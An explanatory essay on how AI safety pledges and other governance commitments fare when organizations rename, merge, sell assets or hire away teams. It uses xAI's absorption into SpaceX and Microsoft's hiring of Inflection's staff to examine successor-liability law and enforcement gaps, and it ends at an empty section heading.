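# Writing AI governance commitments that survive changes in organizational form

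## How a text picks out an organization, and how organizations change

An AI governance commitment is a text that states what an organization will do about the risks of artificial intelligence. It may be a voluntary pledge, a contract, a regulator's order or a published company policy. Statutes and forecasting questions also have to indicate whose conduct counts. Most of these texts name a company, a board committee, a policy document or a government institute. Organizations change their names, owners and legal forms, sometimes within a year or two, but the text usually stays the same, so later readers have to work out whom it refers to.

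On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among them. Each company was to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the most extreme circumstances, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The business was renamed SpaceXAI on July 6, and on October 4 Musk announced that it would become SpaceXSI, without saying when (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). Suppose that in December 2026 engineers in that business are working on a model whose risks they cannot bring below the thresholds. The promise might apply to the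 subsidiary that SpaceX acquired, to SpaceX as a whole, or to nobody.

The wording of the pledge does not settle the matter. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the pledge in an archive of AI laws and policies, refers to "the above organisations". It does not define the company names it lists, and it has no clause on buyers, subsidiaries or new names. SpaceX faced the same ambiguity when it prepared to sell shares to the public, and it defined the name. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus dated June 1, "xAI" means X.AI Holdings LLC or, before the merger, X.AI Holdings Corp., together with its subsidiaries. An investor can therefore tell which companies the name covers at which date.

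### The parts of a company

A corporation is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts and defend a lawsuit in its own name. "xAI" in the pledge is a trade name, and one trade name can cover several legal persons. The charter is the founding document that a corporation files with a state. It sets out details such as the corporation's name, purpose and classes of shares. The bylaws contain more detailed internal rules. The board of directors, which the shareholders normally elect, oversees the business and appoints the chief executive.

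Control is the power to direct a company, usually by appointing and removing its directors. It need not match the share of stock that someone owns. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, lists about 8.2 billion Class A shares and 5.3 billion Class B shares as of October 15, 2026. According to the prospectus, each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten. Class B is therefore 39% of the stock but has about 87% of the votes, and its holders also elect a majority of the board. At such a company, a holder can meet a threshold of "half the votes" without meeting one of "half the shares", or the reverse. Lawyers use the word affiliate for any entity that controls a company, is controlled by it, or has the same controller.

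A nonprofit corporation cannot pay profits to shareholders, but it can control a business that does, typically through a right to appoint the directors. It is then the nonprofit parent of that business, as the OpenAI Foundation is at OpenAI. The two remain separate legal persons, so a promise by one does not automatically bind the other.

The business under such a parent may be a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* defines this as a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit identified in its charter. Directors have a good deal of discretion, because a decision satisfies this duty if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

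Delaware's courts first ruled on that duty on July 29, 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). Two investors had bought debt that would raise their stake in a PBC from about 25% to nearly 85% once they exchanged it for shares, and other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. Directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that directors of a PBC must weigh all three interests even when they sell control, and it dismissed the claims. A company can also give up PBC status. Delaware in 2020 dropped the supermajority vote that shareholders had needed to take a company into or out of that status, according to a note by the law firm Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply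 to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). A reader told that a company is a PBC therefore learns something about what its directors must consider, but much less about what they will decide or what the company will be in five years.

A forecasting question asks about a future event, such as "Will xAI publish a new safety framework before July 2027?" Forecasters give probabilities, and after the deadline someone decides the answer under written rules called resolution criteria. If the business has another name by then, that person has the same problem as the reader of the Seoul pledge, and forecasters' scores or money depend on the ruling.

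### Seven kinds of reference

Drafters can indicate an organization in at least seven ways:

- By name: "xAI will publish a safety framework."
- By legal person: "X.AI Holdings Corp. will publish a safety framework."
- By control: "Every AI developer that Elon Musk controls will publish a safety framework."
- By function: "Whoever trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations will publish a safety framework."
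- By asset: "Whoever holds the weights of Grok (the learned numbers that make up xAI's model) will guard them against theft."
- By office-holder: "The chair of OpenAI's safety committee may delay a release."
- By document: "Anthropic will follow its Responsible Scaling Policy", the company's published rules for dangerous models.

A reference by document also requires a choice between a fixed reference, which means the document as it stood on a certain date, and a moving reference, which means the document with all later amendments. SpaceX's prospectus uses both. It defines the bylaws and the charter as the versions due to take effect with the share sale, but adds "as amended and restated from time to time" only for the bylaws.

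Real texts mix these methods, often without any sign that the drafters chose them. The Seoul pledge identifies its signatories by name but the models it covers by function. It applies to "frontier AI", which it defines as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises every few months. On a literal reading, a signatory whose models fall behind the leaders drops out of the pledge, even if the organization hasn't changed, and returns when it catches up. The pledge also gives a company's "home government" a part in setting thresholds. This is the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, so moving the headquarters abroad would replace it. The list of names changes only when someone edits it. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for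 the pledge, further organisations were added on February 7, 2025. A definition by function would have covered any newcomer from the day it trained a large enough model, but could not have made the newcomer agree to the pledge.

### Nine kinds of change

The table pairs the seven kinds of reference with the changes organizations commonly undergo. It assumes the text has no clause about successors, meaning the persons or bodies that take over another's business, assets, duties or functions.

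| Change | References that still find the right party | References that miss or become doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming: the same legal person takes a new name | Legal person, control, function, asset, office-holder, document | Name, if the reader is literal |
| Conversion: a company takes another legal form, such as an LLC or a PBC | Name, control, function, asset; usually legal person | Any wording that includes the old form ("the nonprofit"); office-holder, if the new form has no such office |
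| Merger: one company absorbs another | Function, asset; legal person, for duties that pass to the surviving company | Name, office-holder and document of the absorbed company |
| Asset purchase: a buyer takes property or contracts but not the company | Function, asset | Legal person and control, which lead to the seller; name, which may go to the buyer |
| Spin-off: a company puts part of its business into a new company and gives up the shares | Function, asset | Name, legal person and control, if the relevant part has left |
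| Change of control: the company gets a new controller | Name, legal person, function, asset, office-holder, document | Control, if the text names the old controller |
| Dissolution: the company winds up and ceases to exist | Asset, if someone acquired the weights; function, if someone continues the work | Name, legal person, control, office-holder, document |
| Transfer of functions: the work moves to another body and the old one may remain | Function | Name, legal person, office-holder and document, which may stay with a body that has no work |
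| Amendment of its own rules: the charter, bylaws or policy changes | Name, legal person, control, function, asset | Document, if the text does not specify a version; office-holder, if the new rules reduce the office's powers |

Mergers and conversions do less damage to commitments than the number of doubtful entries suggests, because company law preserves some obligations. Under the Delaware Code's *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations following merger* (2025), all "debts, liabilities and duties" of the merging companies attach to the surviving one, and others can enforce them as if it had contracted them itself. A company that converts into a Delaware partnership likewise keeps its debts, liabilities and duties under the Delaware Code. These rules carry over obligations that already had legal force, which a voluntary pledge probably lacks.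 A merger can therefore bind the surviving company to another company's office lease but not to its safety pledge.

A buyer can also keep a target's debts and duties where they are through a triangular merger, in which it acquires the target through a subsidiary of its own. Musk used this structure for xAI, according to Reuters' February 2026 report *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*, which relied on people familiar with the deal. xAI became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, and its debts, liabilities and contracts remain separate from those of its parent. If "xAI" in the Seoul pledge means a legal person, the pledge refers to that subsidiary, and SpaceX itself has not made it.

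Control of an organization can pass through a loan, without a merger or a new name, as in the case Simmerman and colleagues describe. A company can also acquire a new parent without a change of control as its contracts define it. Contracts behind xAI's debt provided for repayment on a change of control, but made an exception for "permitted holders", a term that covers the principal investor and that investor's affiliates. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, told Reuters that SpaceX would presumably count as an affiliate of Musk. On that reading, xAI's merger with SpaceX, which Reuters described as the largest in history, did not trigger the repayment provision, because control stayed with Musk and his affiliates.

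### Escape and hollowing

Organizational change defeats a commitment in two ways. One is escape, where the activity the commitment was meant to govern continues but the text no longer covers it. If only an organization called "xAI" has to keep the Seoul promise, the promise lapsed when the business became SpaceXAI, even though the business still develops the Grok models. Few people would defend such a literal reading of a pledge, but it is a more serious possibility with a forecasting question, where whoever decides the answer may feel bound to the exact words.

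The other is hollowing, in which an organization or rule keeps its name but loses its substance. Suppose SpaceX moved all work on Grok from X.AI Holdings LLC to a different subsidiary. The LLC and its promise would still exist, but the LLC would have no model for the promise to apply to. Rules can be hollowed out too. The signatories in Seoul reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they explain the changes in public updates. A company could therefore replace a strict safety framework with a lax one under the same title and satisfy that clause by publishing its reasons. Hollowing is the harder of the two to notice, because anyone who checks will still find the company, committee or policy under its old name.

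A reference to a legal person still works however many times the organization changes its name, but it is useless once the work moves to another legal person. Referring to whoever performs a particular function avoids that problem, but it also covers companies the drafters never had in mind, and it cannot hold a particular company to a promise that only that company made.

### Who can enforce the text

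The harm from a gap in the wording depends on who can enforce the text. A pledge usually gives nobody the right to sue. The Seoul text describes its terms as voluntary and sets up no body to judge compliance. Governments, journalists and customers can object to a breach, and a consumer-protection agency may have a case if a company misleads the public about its practices. The parties to a contract can sue each other, but outsiders normally cannot sue, even if the contract exists to protect them. A court or regulator that issues an order can punish disobedience and can often revise the order when the company changes form.

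A statute applies to everyone who fits its description, but only the officials or private persons it empowers can bring a case, and that group may be small. Under Delaware's PBC law, for example, only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. Directors also owe no duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so the people a PBC's charter promises to benefit have no claim of their own.

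There is not even a small group of this kind for xAI's 2024 promise. No court or agency is responsible for deciding whether the promise applies to the subsidiary, to SpaceX or to nobody, so in practice SpaceX can adopt whichever reading it prefers.

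## Successor law when the text is silent, tested on Microsoft and Inflection

If a text has no clause on successors, a court uses general company law to decide who owes an obligation. In the United States the result depends mainly on how the business changed hands. In a statutory merger, which follows the procedure in a state's corporation law, debts and duties pass to the surviving company. Under the Delaware Code the survivor also inherits the "restrictions" and "disabilities" of the merging companies, so a legal limit on what the absorbed company could do becomes a limit on the survivor. Creditors usually have no say in a merger, and if debts did not pass to the survivor, the merger would wipe out the debts of any company that ceased to exist. In a conversion, a share purchase or a triangular merger, the company that owes the debts still exists and continues to owe them.

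An asset purchase has the opposite result. The buyer takes the property it pays for and none of the seller's obligations, unless it agrees to assume them. *Successor Liability* (Matheson, 2011) illustrates the rule with a used car whose owner still owes a bank money for it and has injured a pedestrian with it. If the owner sells the car, neither the bank nor the pedestrian can collect from the buyer. The rule rests partly on fairness, since people should not have to perform contracts they never made or pay for injuries they did not cause. It also makes assets easier to sell, because buyers would pay less for a car or a factory that might come with a large lawsuit.

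If the seller pays out the proceeds to its shareholders and dissolves, anyone with a claim against it has nobody to sue, while the business carries on under a new owner. Courts have responded with exceptions to the rule. A buyer that falls under one can lose far more than it gained because, as Matheson points out, the claimant can go after all of the buyer's assets, not just the ones it bought.

### The four exceptions

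Most states recognize four exceptions, and assumption is the least controversial. A buyer has to pay if it agreed to, whether expressly or through its conduct. Loose wording is the danger for buyers. In *Successor Liability in Asset Acquisition Transactions*, a memorandum for a committee of the American Bar Association, Hirschoff, Lawrence and Peters (2019) cite a buyer that had agreed to discharge "all debts, obligations, contracts and liabilities of the seller", which the court held to cover unforeseen injuries from the seller's products. The law firm Taft also warns, in *Successor Liability Risks in Asset Purchase Agreements*, that companies often reassure customers and staff by describing a sale as "a seamless continuation" of the business, and that claimants later use such messages to argue that the buyer took on the seller's obligations.

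The second exception is fraud, which applies when the parties arrange the sale to escape the seller's debts, for instance by setting up the buyer solely to put assets out of creditors' reach or by agreeing on a fictitious price.

The third is the de facto merger, an asset purchase that has the effect of a merger. Courts first used the idea to help shareholders who objected to a deal. In a merger they could have demanded a fair price for their shares, and management had avoided that by selling the assets instead. Creditors now rely on it more. According to Matheson, courts traditionally looked for four things:

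- The seller's owners become owners of the buyer.
- The seller stops doing business and dissolves as soon as possible.
- The buyer assumes the liabilities it needs to keep the business running without interruption.
- The buyer keeps the seller's managers, staff, premises, assets and general operations.

The fourth exception, mere continuation, covers a buyer that is really the seller in what one court called a "new hat". The usual signs are that the two companies share officers, directors and shareholders, and that only one of them exists after the sale. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes summaries of US law, justified the last two exceptions by arguing that if a change of form were enough to shed liabilities, companies could do so every few years at almost no cost, and would have less reason to make safe products.

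### Delaware, Pennsylvania and New York

States use the same names for these exceptions but define them differently. Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, applies the strictest version of the de facto merger. According to a law firm's summary quoted in Jenkins's blog post *Successor Liability* (2024), the seller must transfer all its assets, the buyer must pay the seller's shareholders directly in stock, and the buyer must agree to assume all the seller's debts and liabilities. A claimant who can prove that agreement hardly needs the exception, because the buyer has already agreed to pay. Hirschoff and colleagues found no decision under Delaware law that held a buyer liable as a de facto merger without fraud or some similar unfairness.

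Texas has abolished de facto merger and mere continuation by statute. In a 2004 Texas case, which Hirschoff and colleagues also describe, a sales agency relied on contracts that purported to bind the other party's "successors and assigns". The court held that those words could not bind a company that had bought the other party's assets without expressly agreeing to the contracts. Such a clause is a promise by the original company, not by the buyer. To bind an asset buyer in Texas, the drafter would have to get the original company to promise not to sell unless the buyer expressly agrees to the commitments.

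Pennsylvania law is more favorable to claimants, as a dispute over accounting software shows. Fizzano Brothers, a concrete business, licensed the software from SDG. In 2000 another company, XLN, bought SDG's shares with promissory notes. Fizzano had trouble with the software and sued XLN in 2001. Two years later, while the case was pending, XLN sold nearly all its assets to another company, XLNT. XLNT took over the debt to SDG's former shareholders but not any liability to Fizzano. XLN and XLNT had no shareholders in common.

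*Corporate Successor Liability Expanded Under De Facto Merger Doctrine* (The Legal Intelligencer, 2012) reports that the trial court held XLNT liable without requiring continuity of ownership, because the other three de facto merger factors were present. An appeals court reversed, holding that a de facto merger requires continuity of ownership. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court agreed in 2012 that contract claims require it, but rejected the appeals court's "narrow and mechanical" view of what that means and said that "some sort of" continuing ownership interest would be enough. Pennsylvania's merger statute lets shareholders of the absorbed company receive debt or cash instead of new shares, so the court saw no reason to insist on shares in a de facto merger. It noted that the same software had been the main asset of all three companies, and that SDG's two principal shareholders, who had developed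 it, later held important jobs at both XLN and XLNT.

The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether XLNT had to pay the $114,000 judgment. Barley Snyder's *De Facto Merger Doctrine and Successor Liability under Pennsylvania Law* (2013) notes that the court left the key phrase, "stockholder interest", undefined. A later Pennsylvania case, *Campbell v. WeCare*, limited what counts as continuity of ownership. A customer owed a hauling company $120,472 in unpaid bills when the customer sold most of its assets. The customer's founder got an executive job with the buyer and an option on up to 1% of its stock. The trial court treated that as continuity of ownership, but the appeals court disagreed, according to the lawyers Kelley and Milliron, because the founder had received no actual ownership interest in the sale. In Massachusetts, by contrast, it was enough for a de facto merger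 that a seller's sole shareholder became a director of the buyer and owned 12.5% of it.

New York has a strict rule on de facto mergers of this kind but a loose one on mere continuation. West's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* describes a 2025 case about the US arm of Hunter, the maker of rubber boots. Two companies bought its assets but left its Manhattan office lease behind. The landlord sued them for the unpaid rent, and an appeals court let the claim go to trial even though the buyers and seller had no owners in common. New York courts consider whether substantially all the assets moved, whether the sale in effect extinguished the seller, and whether the buyer kept the name, some of the officers or employees, and the business. West objects that nearly every sale of a whole business meets that description.

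The claimant is not a party to the purchase agreement, so the buyer and seller cannot bind the claimant by choosing a favorable state's law in it. Jenkins's source reports that courts usually apply the law of the state where the liability arose. Some courts apply the law of the seller's home state instead, and Hirschoff and colleagues suggest that a seller could prepare for those courts by converting into a Texas or Delaware company before the sale. A change of legal form that looks harmless on its own can therefore make it easier to escape liability later.

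Good figures on how often claimants win are hard to find. Hirschoff and colleagues searched a legal database for decisions that discuss both successor liability and de facto mergers, and found 755 in the five years to June 2018, against 266 in the five years to June 1998. Matheson found more than 500 decisions mentioning successor liability between January 2010 and October 2011. Both counts include cases in which the court considered the doctrine and rejected it. Taft reports that the number of successful claims has been rising steadily but gives no numbers. The counts do show that buyers face more litigation over successor liability than they used to. It is risky for a company to rely on an asset purchase to leave a liability behind, and for a claimant to rely on a court to stop it.

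### Wider tests for injured consumers and workers

Some courts go beyond the four exceptions to protect a particular group of people. The Supreme Court of California created the product-line rule in *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977), after a man fell from a ladder whose manufacturer had sold its business and dissolved. Under the rule, a company that buys a product line and keeps making the same product can be liable for defects in units the seller made. Courts consider whether the sale destroyed the injured person's remedy against the seller, whether the buyer can spread the cost of injuries over its own sales, and whether liability is fair given that the buyer profits from the seller's reputation. Hirschoff and colleagues count only seven states that have adopted the rule, and those states apply it only to claims over defective products.

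Michigan's highest court had taken a similar step a year earlier by dropping the requirement of common ownership in product liability cases. The court saw no reason for compensation to depend on whether the factory's buyer paid in cash or in shares, since the victim of a defective machine suffers the same injury either way. Few other states followed.

Federal labor law has gone furthest in imposing duties on successors. In *NLRB v. Burns International Security Services* (1972), Burns won a contract to guard an aircraft plant and hired 27 guards who had worked there for its competitor Wackenhut. Burns bought nothing from Wackenhut, but the US Supreme Court held that it had to bargain with the guards' union because most of its guards at the plant came from the workforce the union represented. Burns did not have to honor Wackenhut's contract with the union, since an employer should not have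 to keep promises it never made.

In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), the labor board had ordered a soft-drink company to reinstate a driver it had unlawfully fired and pay his lost wages. Another company then bought the business, knowing about the order. The Supreme Court held that the board could make the buyer reinstate the driver and share liability for the back pay.

In *Fall River Dyeing v. NLRB* (1987), a former officer and a customer of a failed textile-dyeing company formed a new company, bought the plant and machinery, and reopened after about seven months with mostly the same workers. The Court considered whether the business was essentially the same, whether the employees did the same jobs under the same supervisors, and whether the process, products and customers had changed. It found "substantial continuity" between the two businesses and required the new one to bargain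 with the old union. The law firm Dykema quotes a passage giving the policy behind this, which is that workers' choice of a union should be "not subject to the vagaries of an enterprise's transformation".

Lower courts have since extended this approach to wage, discrimination and pension claims. They generally ask whether the operations and workforce continued, whether the new employer knew of the old one's legal obligation, and whether the old employer could still provide adequate relief. A disclaimer in the purchase agreement does not necessarily protect the buyer.

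Courts have been reluctant to extend these cases beyond labor and employment, although they look promising for AI commitments because they follow the people and the work and give little weight to corporate form. Hirschoff and colleagues describe a federal appeals court that refused in 2005 to use substantial continuity to enforce a patent judgment, and another that refused in 2016 to use it for fraud against the government. Courts once relied on it in environmental cases, but many have moved away from it since the Supreme Court warned in 1998 against inventing special rules of corporate liability for one statute. A claimant needs a federal law whose purpose would be undermined without the broader test, and a voluntary AI pledge has no such law behind it.

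### What Inflection promised and what Microsoft took

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in 2022. The start-up developed large language models and a chatbot called Pi. On July 21, 2023, it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making voluntary commitments at the White House. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft.

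Eight months later Microsoft hired almost the whole team. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation's Hiring of Certain Former Employees of Inflection* (2024), a merger decision, sets out the arrangement. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property, which left Inflection free to use the same technology and license it to others. It paid separately for Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring. It also increased a line of credit to Inflection and agreed to lend back some of the engineers for technical support during a transition period. The published decision omits the sums.

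Inflection remained a separate company. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day Microsoft announced the hires, and shifted its focus from consumers to businesses. It announced a new management team on May 20, 2024, and joined the Seoul pledge the next day.

The White House text has no clause about successors either. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but the text does not cover a sale, a merger or the departure of the staff who would carry the promises out. Like the Seoul pledge, it names the company but defines the models by capability. Its promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than any released at the time. After March 2024, Inflection was still the named company, but most of its ability to build such models had gone to Microsoft.

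Suppose that Inflection's 2023 promise was binding and that someone wanted to hold Microsoft to it as Inflection's successor. The table applies the factors to the terms that the Competition and Markets Authority published.

| Factor | What happened | Supports successor liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft assumed Inflection's obligations | The published terms contain no such promise | No |
| Inflection's owners became owners of Microsoft | Microsoft paid money for the license and the waiver | No |
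| Inflection closed down or dissolved | It continued under new management, with credit from Microsoft | No |
| Microsoft took on the liabilities needed to run the business | Inflection kept its business and Microsoft supplied support services | No |
| Managers and staff moved | Almost the entire team moved, including two of the three founders | Yes |
| Operations continued | The team pursued its plans for consumer AI at Microsoft, but Pi stayed with Inflection | Partly |
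| The companies had the same directors or shareholders | Hoffman sat on both boards, and Microsoft had invested in Inflection | Weakly |
| Microsoft traded on Inflection's name | Microsoft said it did not want a second chatbot or another trademark | No |
| The parties meant to escape liabilities | Both companies gave commercial reasons that the authority found broadly consistent with the evidence | No |

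A claim against Microsoft fails the first step of Delaware's test because Inflection did not transfer all its assets. It fails Pennsylvania's test because there was no continuity of ownership. The two founders who moved got senior jobs, as SDG's shareholders had in *Fizzano*, but *Campbell* suggests that jobs are not enough. Even in New York a claimant would struggle, since Inflection kept its name, its chatbot and the right to license its own models. The product-line rule would help only if a defective product had injured a user who had nobody else to sue.

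The arrangement has most of the features that Hirschoff and colleagues recommend to a buyer worried about successor claims. They advise paying in cash, making sure the seller stays in business with enough money for its creditors, and not posing as the seller's continuation. That does not mean Microsoft designed the deal with Inflection's safety promises in mind, since a business can be transferred without its promises even if nobody intends it. Microsoft told the authority that buying the company outright would have brought no real synergies.

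The labor test comes closest to holding Microsoft liable. The workforce moved and continued similar work, and Microsoft knew of Inflection's promises because it had made the same ones on the same day. The remaining factor is whether Inflection could still provide relief itself. It could probably pay a debt, but having lost the people who build frontier models, it is in no position to keep a promise to test them before release. Successor law developed mainly around claims for money, where the survival of a solvent seller is a good reason to leave the buyer alone. That reason is much weaker when the promise concerns how a team will work and the team has left.

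The gap did little harm in this case because the engineers moved from one signatory to another, and Microsoft had signed both pledges itself. If they had gone to xAI, which was not part of the White House commitments and had not yet signed the Seoul pledge, neither pledge would have covered their work.

### The team as an "enterprise"

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can review a merger only if two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. Microsoft had not bought a company, but the Enterprise Act 2002 defines an enterprise as the activities of a business, or part of them, so an enterprise need not be a legal person. The authority therefore asked whether what Microsoft had acquired gave "a degree of economic continuity" to the activities Inflection had carried on before.

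The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger. AI models go out of date quickly without further development, so the CMA regarded the development team as the core of any business that makes them. Microsoft had obtained Inflection's team, its know-how and access to the intellectual property, which together let the team continue its product plans. The CMA added that hiring a team with relevant know-how might be enough for a merger "even without further assets". It cleared the deal on September 4, 2024, because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and competitors did not see it as a serious constraint.

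The finding gave the authority the power to review the deal but transferred none of Inflection's promises to Microsoft. Drafters can still borrow its definition of an enterprise. A commitment that applied to "the business of developing frontier models, including the team and its know-how" would still have described that business after the engineers moved to Microsoft, whether or not it bound Microsoft. The definition leaves some uncertainty because, as the authority stressed, no particular combination of assets makes an enterprise. Somebody has to judge each case, and a text that names no adjudicator would leave that to the company concerned. Some close relationships also don't count as mergers. The law firm Weil notes that the same authority found Google had no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, in part because their supply and distribution agreements were non-exclusive.

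Deals that move people and technology but leave a company behind have continued. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. The next month Google licensed technology from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its research staff. Days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf, so both Google and Cognition could claim to be its successor. Nvidia made a license-and-hire deal with the chip designer Groq in December 2025, and Google DeepMind made one with the voice-AI company Hume AI in January 2026. Meta, Google and Nvidia had all joined the White House commitments in 2023, so again the staff went to companies that had made similar promises. Scale AI had joined too, and its pledge remains with the company even though its founder left for Meta, now a part-owner.

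### A pledge may not be a liability

The analysis so far assumed that Inflection's promise was binding. Hirschoff and colleagues explain that successor liability is derivative, meaning a successor is liable only to the extent that the seller would have been. If nobody could have sued Inflection for skipping a safety test, nobody can sue Microsoft as its successor. Even a full statutory merger would not have changed that, because a merger does not make an unenforceable statement of intent enforceable.

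One of two arguments that a voluntary pledge can have legal force comes from consumer protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a company's published privacy policy as a promise that the company can be penalized for breaking. That promise still applies after an acquisition. When Facebook was buying the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, the FTC's head of consumer protection wrote to both companies that WhatsApp's privacy promises to its users would continue to apply under the new owner, and that breaking them could violate the Act.

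A safety pledge is a harder case. The FTC would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. That is plausible if a company falsely advertises its chatbot as independently tested, but less so for a document addressed to governments that few customers have read. WhatsApp also kept its name, its users and their data under Facebook, whereas Inflection's engineers moved to Microsoft without Pi's users. A case against Microsoft would have to rest mainly on what Microsoft told its own customers, so it would need no successor doctrine, and Inflection's promise would add little.

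The other argument is promissory estoppel, a rule that lets courts enforce some promises without a contract. The promisor must have had reason to expect that someone would act on the promise, someone must have done so, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. A hospital might have chosen Inflection's model over a cheaper one because Inflection had promised outside testing, and then paid to replace it when the testing never took place. A court could plausibly compensate that hospital for the expense. Members of the public who merely felt reassured by the pledge would have no claim. Words like "voluntary" and "intend" also make it easier for a company to argue that nobody should have relied on its pledge.

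If the hospital won, its award would be an ordinary debt, and successor law could in principle make a buyer liable for it. But the hospital's claim would be against Inflection, which stayed in business after the deal. To collect from Microsoft, the hospital would still need one of the exceptions to apply, and on the published facts none does. Even if it collected, the award would compensate the hospital for its own loss but would not require Microsoft to test any models.

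## xAI, from public benefit corporation to part of SpaceX

Unlike the Inflection deal, in which the engineers left their old company behind, xAI's business kept its chatbot, Grok, while the companies around it changed. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in Nevada. It gave up that status in May 2024, the same month it joined the Seoul pledge. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarizes CNBC's reporting, says xAI did so in a filing with Nevada's secretary of state. A year later, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, still called xAI "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk" in a court filing.

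A company that drops PBC status keeps its name and remains the same legal person, so outsiders can easily miss the change unless they look up the filing. PBC status also achieved little while xAI had it. MediaPost reports that xAI failed to deliver annual reports on its social and environmental impact.

On March 28, 2025, xAI acquired X Holdings Corp., the owner of the social network X (formerly Twitter). TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* infers from Nevada filings and press reports that this deal put a new holding company above two operating companies, one for AI and one for the social network. SpaceX acquired the holding company, X.AI Holdings Corp., on February 2, 2026.

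In May 2026 Musk wrote on X that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, which he described as "the AI products from SpaceX". Republic World's *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company* adds that 11 of xAI's 12 founders had reportedly left by April, so only Musk remained.

SpaceX's filings did not confirm this at first. The first public draft of its prospectus, filed later that month, still described xAI as a subsidiary with its own regulatory risks, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). The June 1 draft defined "xAI" as X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries. SpaceX listed its shares on June 12, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*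 (2026) gives the price as $135. The listing brought new shareholders into the parent company but left its subsidiaries unchanged. The prospectus stated that Musk would still control the election of the whole board.

xAI's account on X announced the new brand in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). By August, Engadget was calling the business "the division previously known as xAI". Ending a Nevada company requires a filing with the secretary of state, and nobody has reported one for X.AI Holdings LLC. On the public evidence, the LLC still exists under SpaceX, and the business trades under another name.

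### How SpaceX bought xAI

If xAI had merged directly into SpaceX, SpaceX would have owed all of xAI's debts. It used a reverse triangular merger instead, followed by a second merger. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), signed on January 31, sets out the steps:

1. SpaceX formed two empty Nevada subsidiaries, K2 Merger Sub Inc. and K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC.
2. K2 Merger Sub Inc. merged into X.AI Holdings Corp. and ceased to exist. Each xAI share became a right to 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, although staff could choose $75.46 in cash for shares that were free of restrictions. SpaceX's shares in K2 Merger Sub Inc. became shares in X.AI Holdings Corp., so SpaceX now owned all of it.
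3. Immediately afterwards, X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC and ceased to exist. The LLC took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

The second step is the reverse triangular merger, called "reverse" because the target survives instead of the buyer's subsidiary. X.AI Holdings Corp. remained the same legal person, with the same debts and a new shareholder. Shareholders, including parent corporations, do not normally owe what their company owes. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer, told Reuters that in such a deal "no prior liabilities of the target necessarily become liabilities of the parent". SpaceX had reason to want that protection, because xAI had taken on $12 billion of debt when it acquired X and borrowed at least $5 billion more, and European authorities were investigating X over sexualized fake images made with Grok.

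In the third step, the corporation's debts passed only to the LLC, as the surviving company. Creditors therefore still had a claim against a company one level below SpaceX.

The third step was for tax purposes. A reverse triangular merger on its own is tax-free only if, among other conditions, the target's shareholders give up at least 80% control in exchange for the buyer's voting stock. TaxProf Blog explains that if the target then merges into an LLC, the tax authorities can treat the two steps as one direct merger, which has looser rules on cash and nonvoting stock. The corporation at the top of xAI therefore ceased to exist for a reason unrelated to AI or safety. Anyone who held a binding promise from "X.AI Holdings Corp." on February 1 had to rely on Nevada's merger law to enforce it a few days later.

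### Meso Scale and the limits of a ban on assignment

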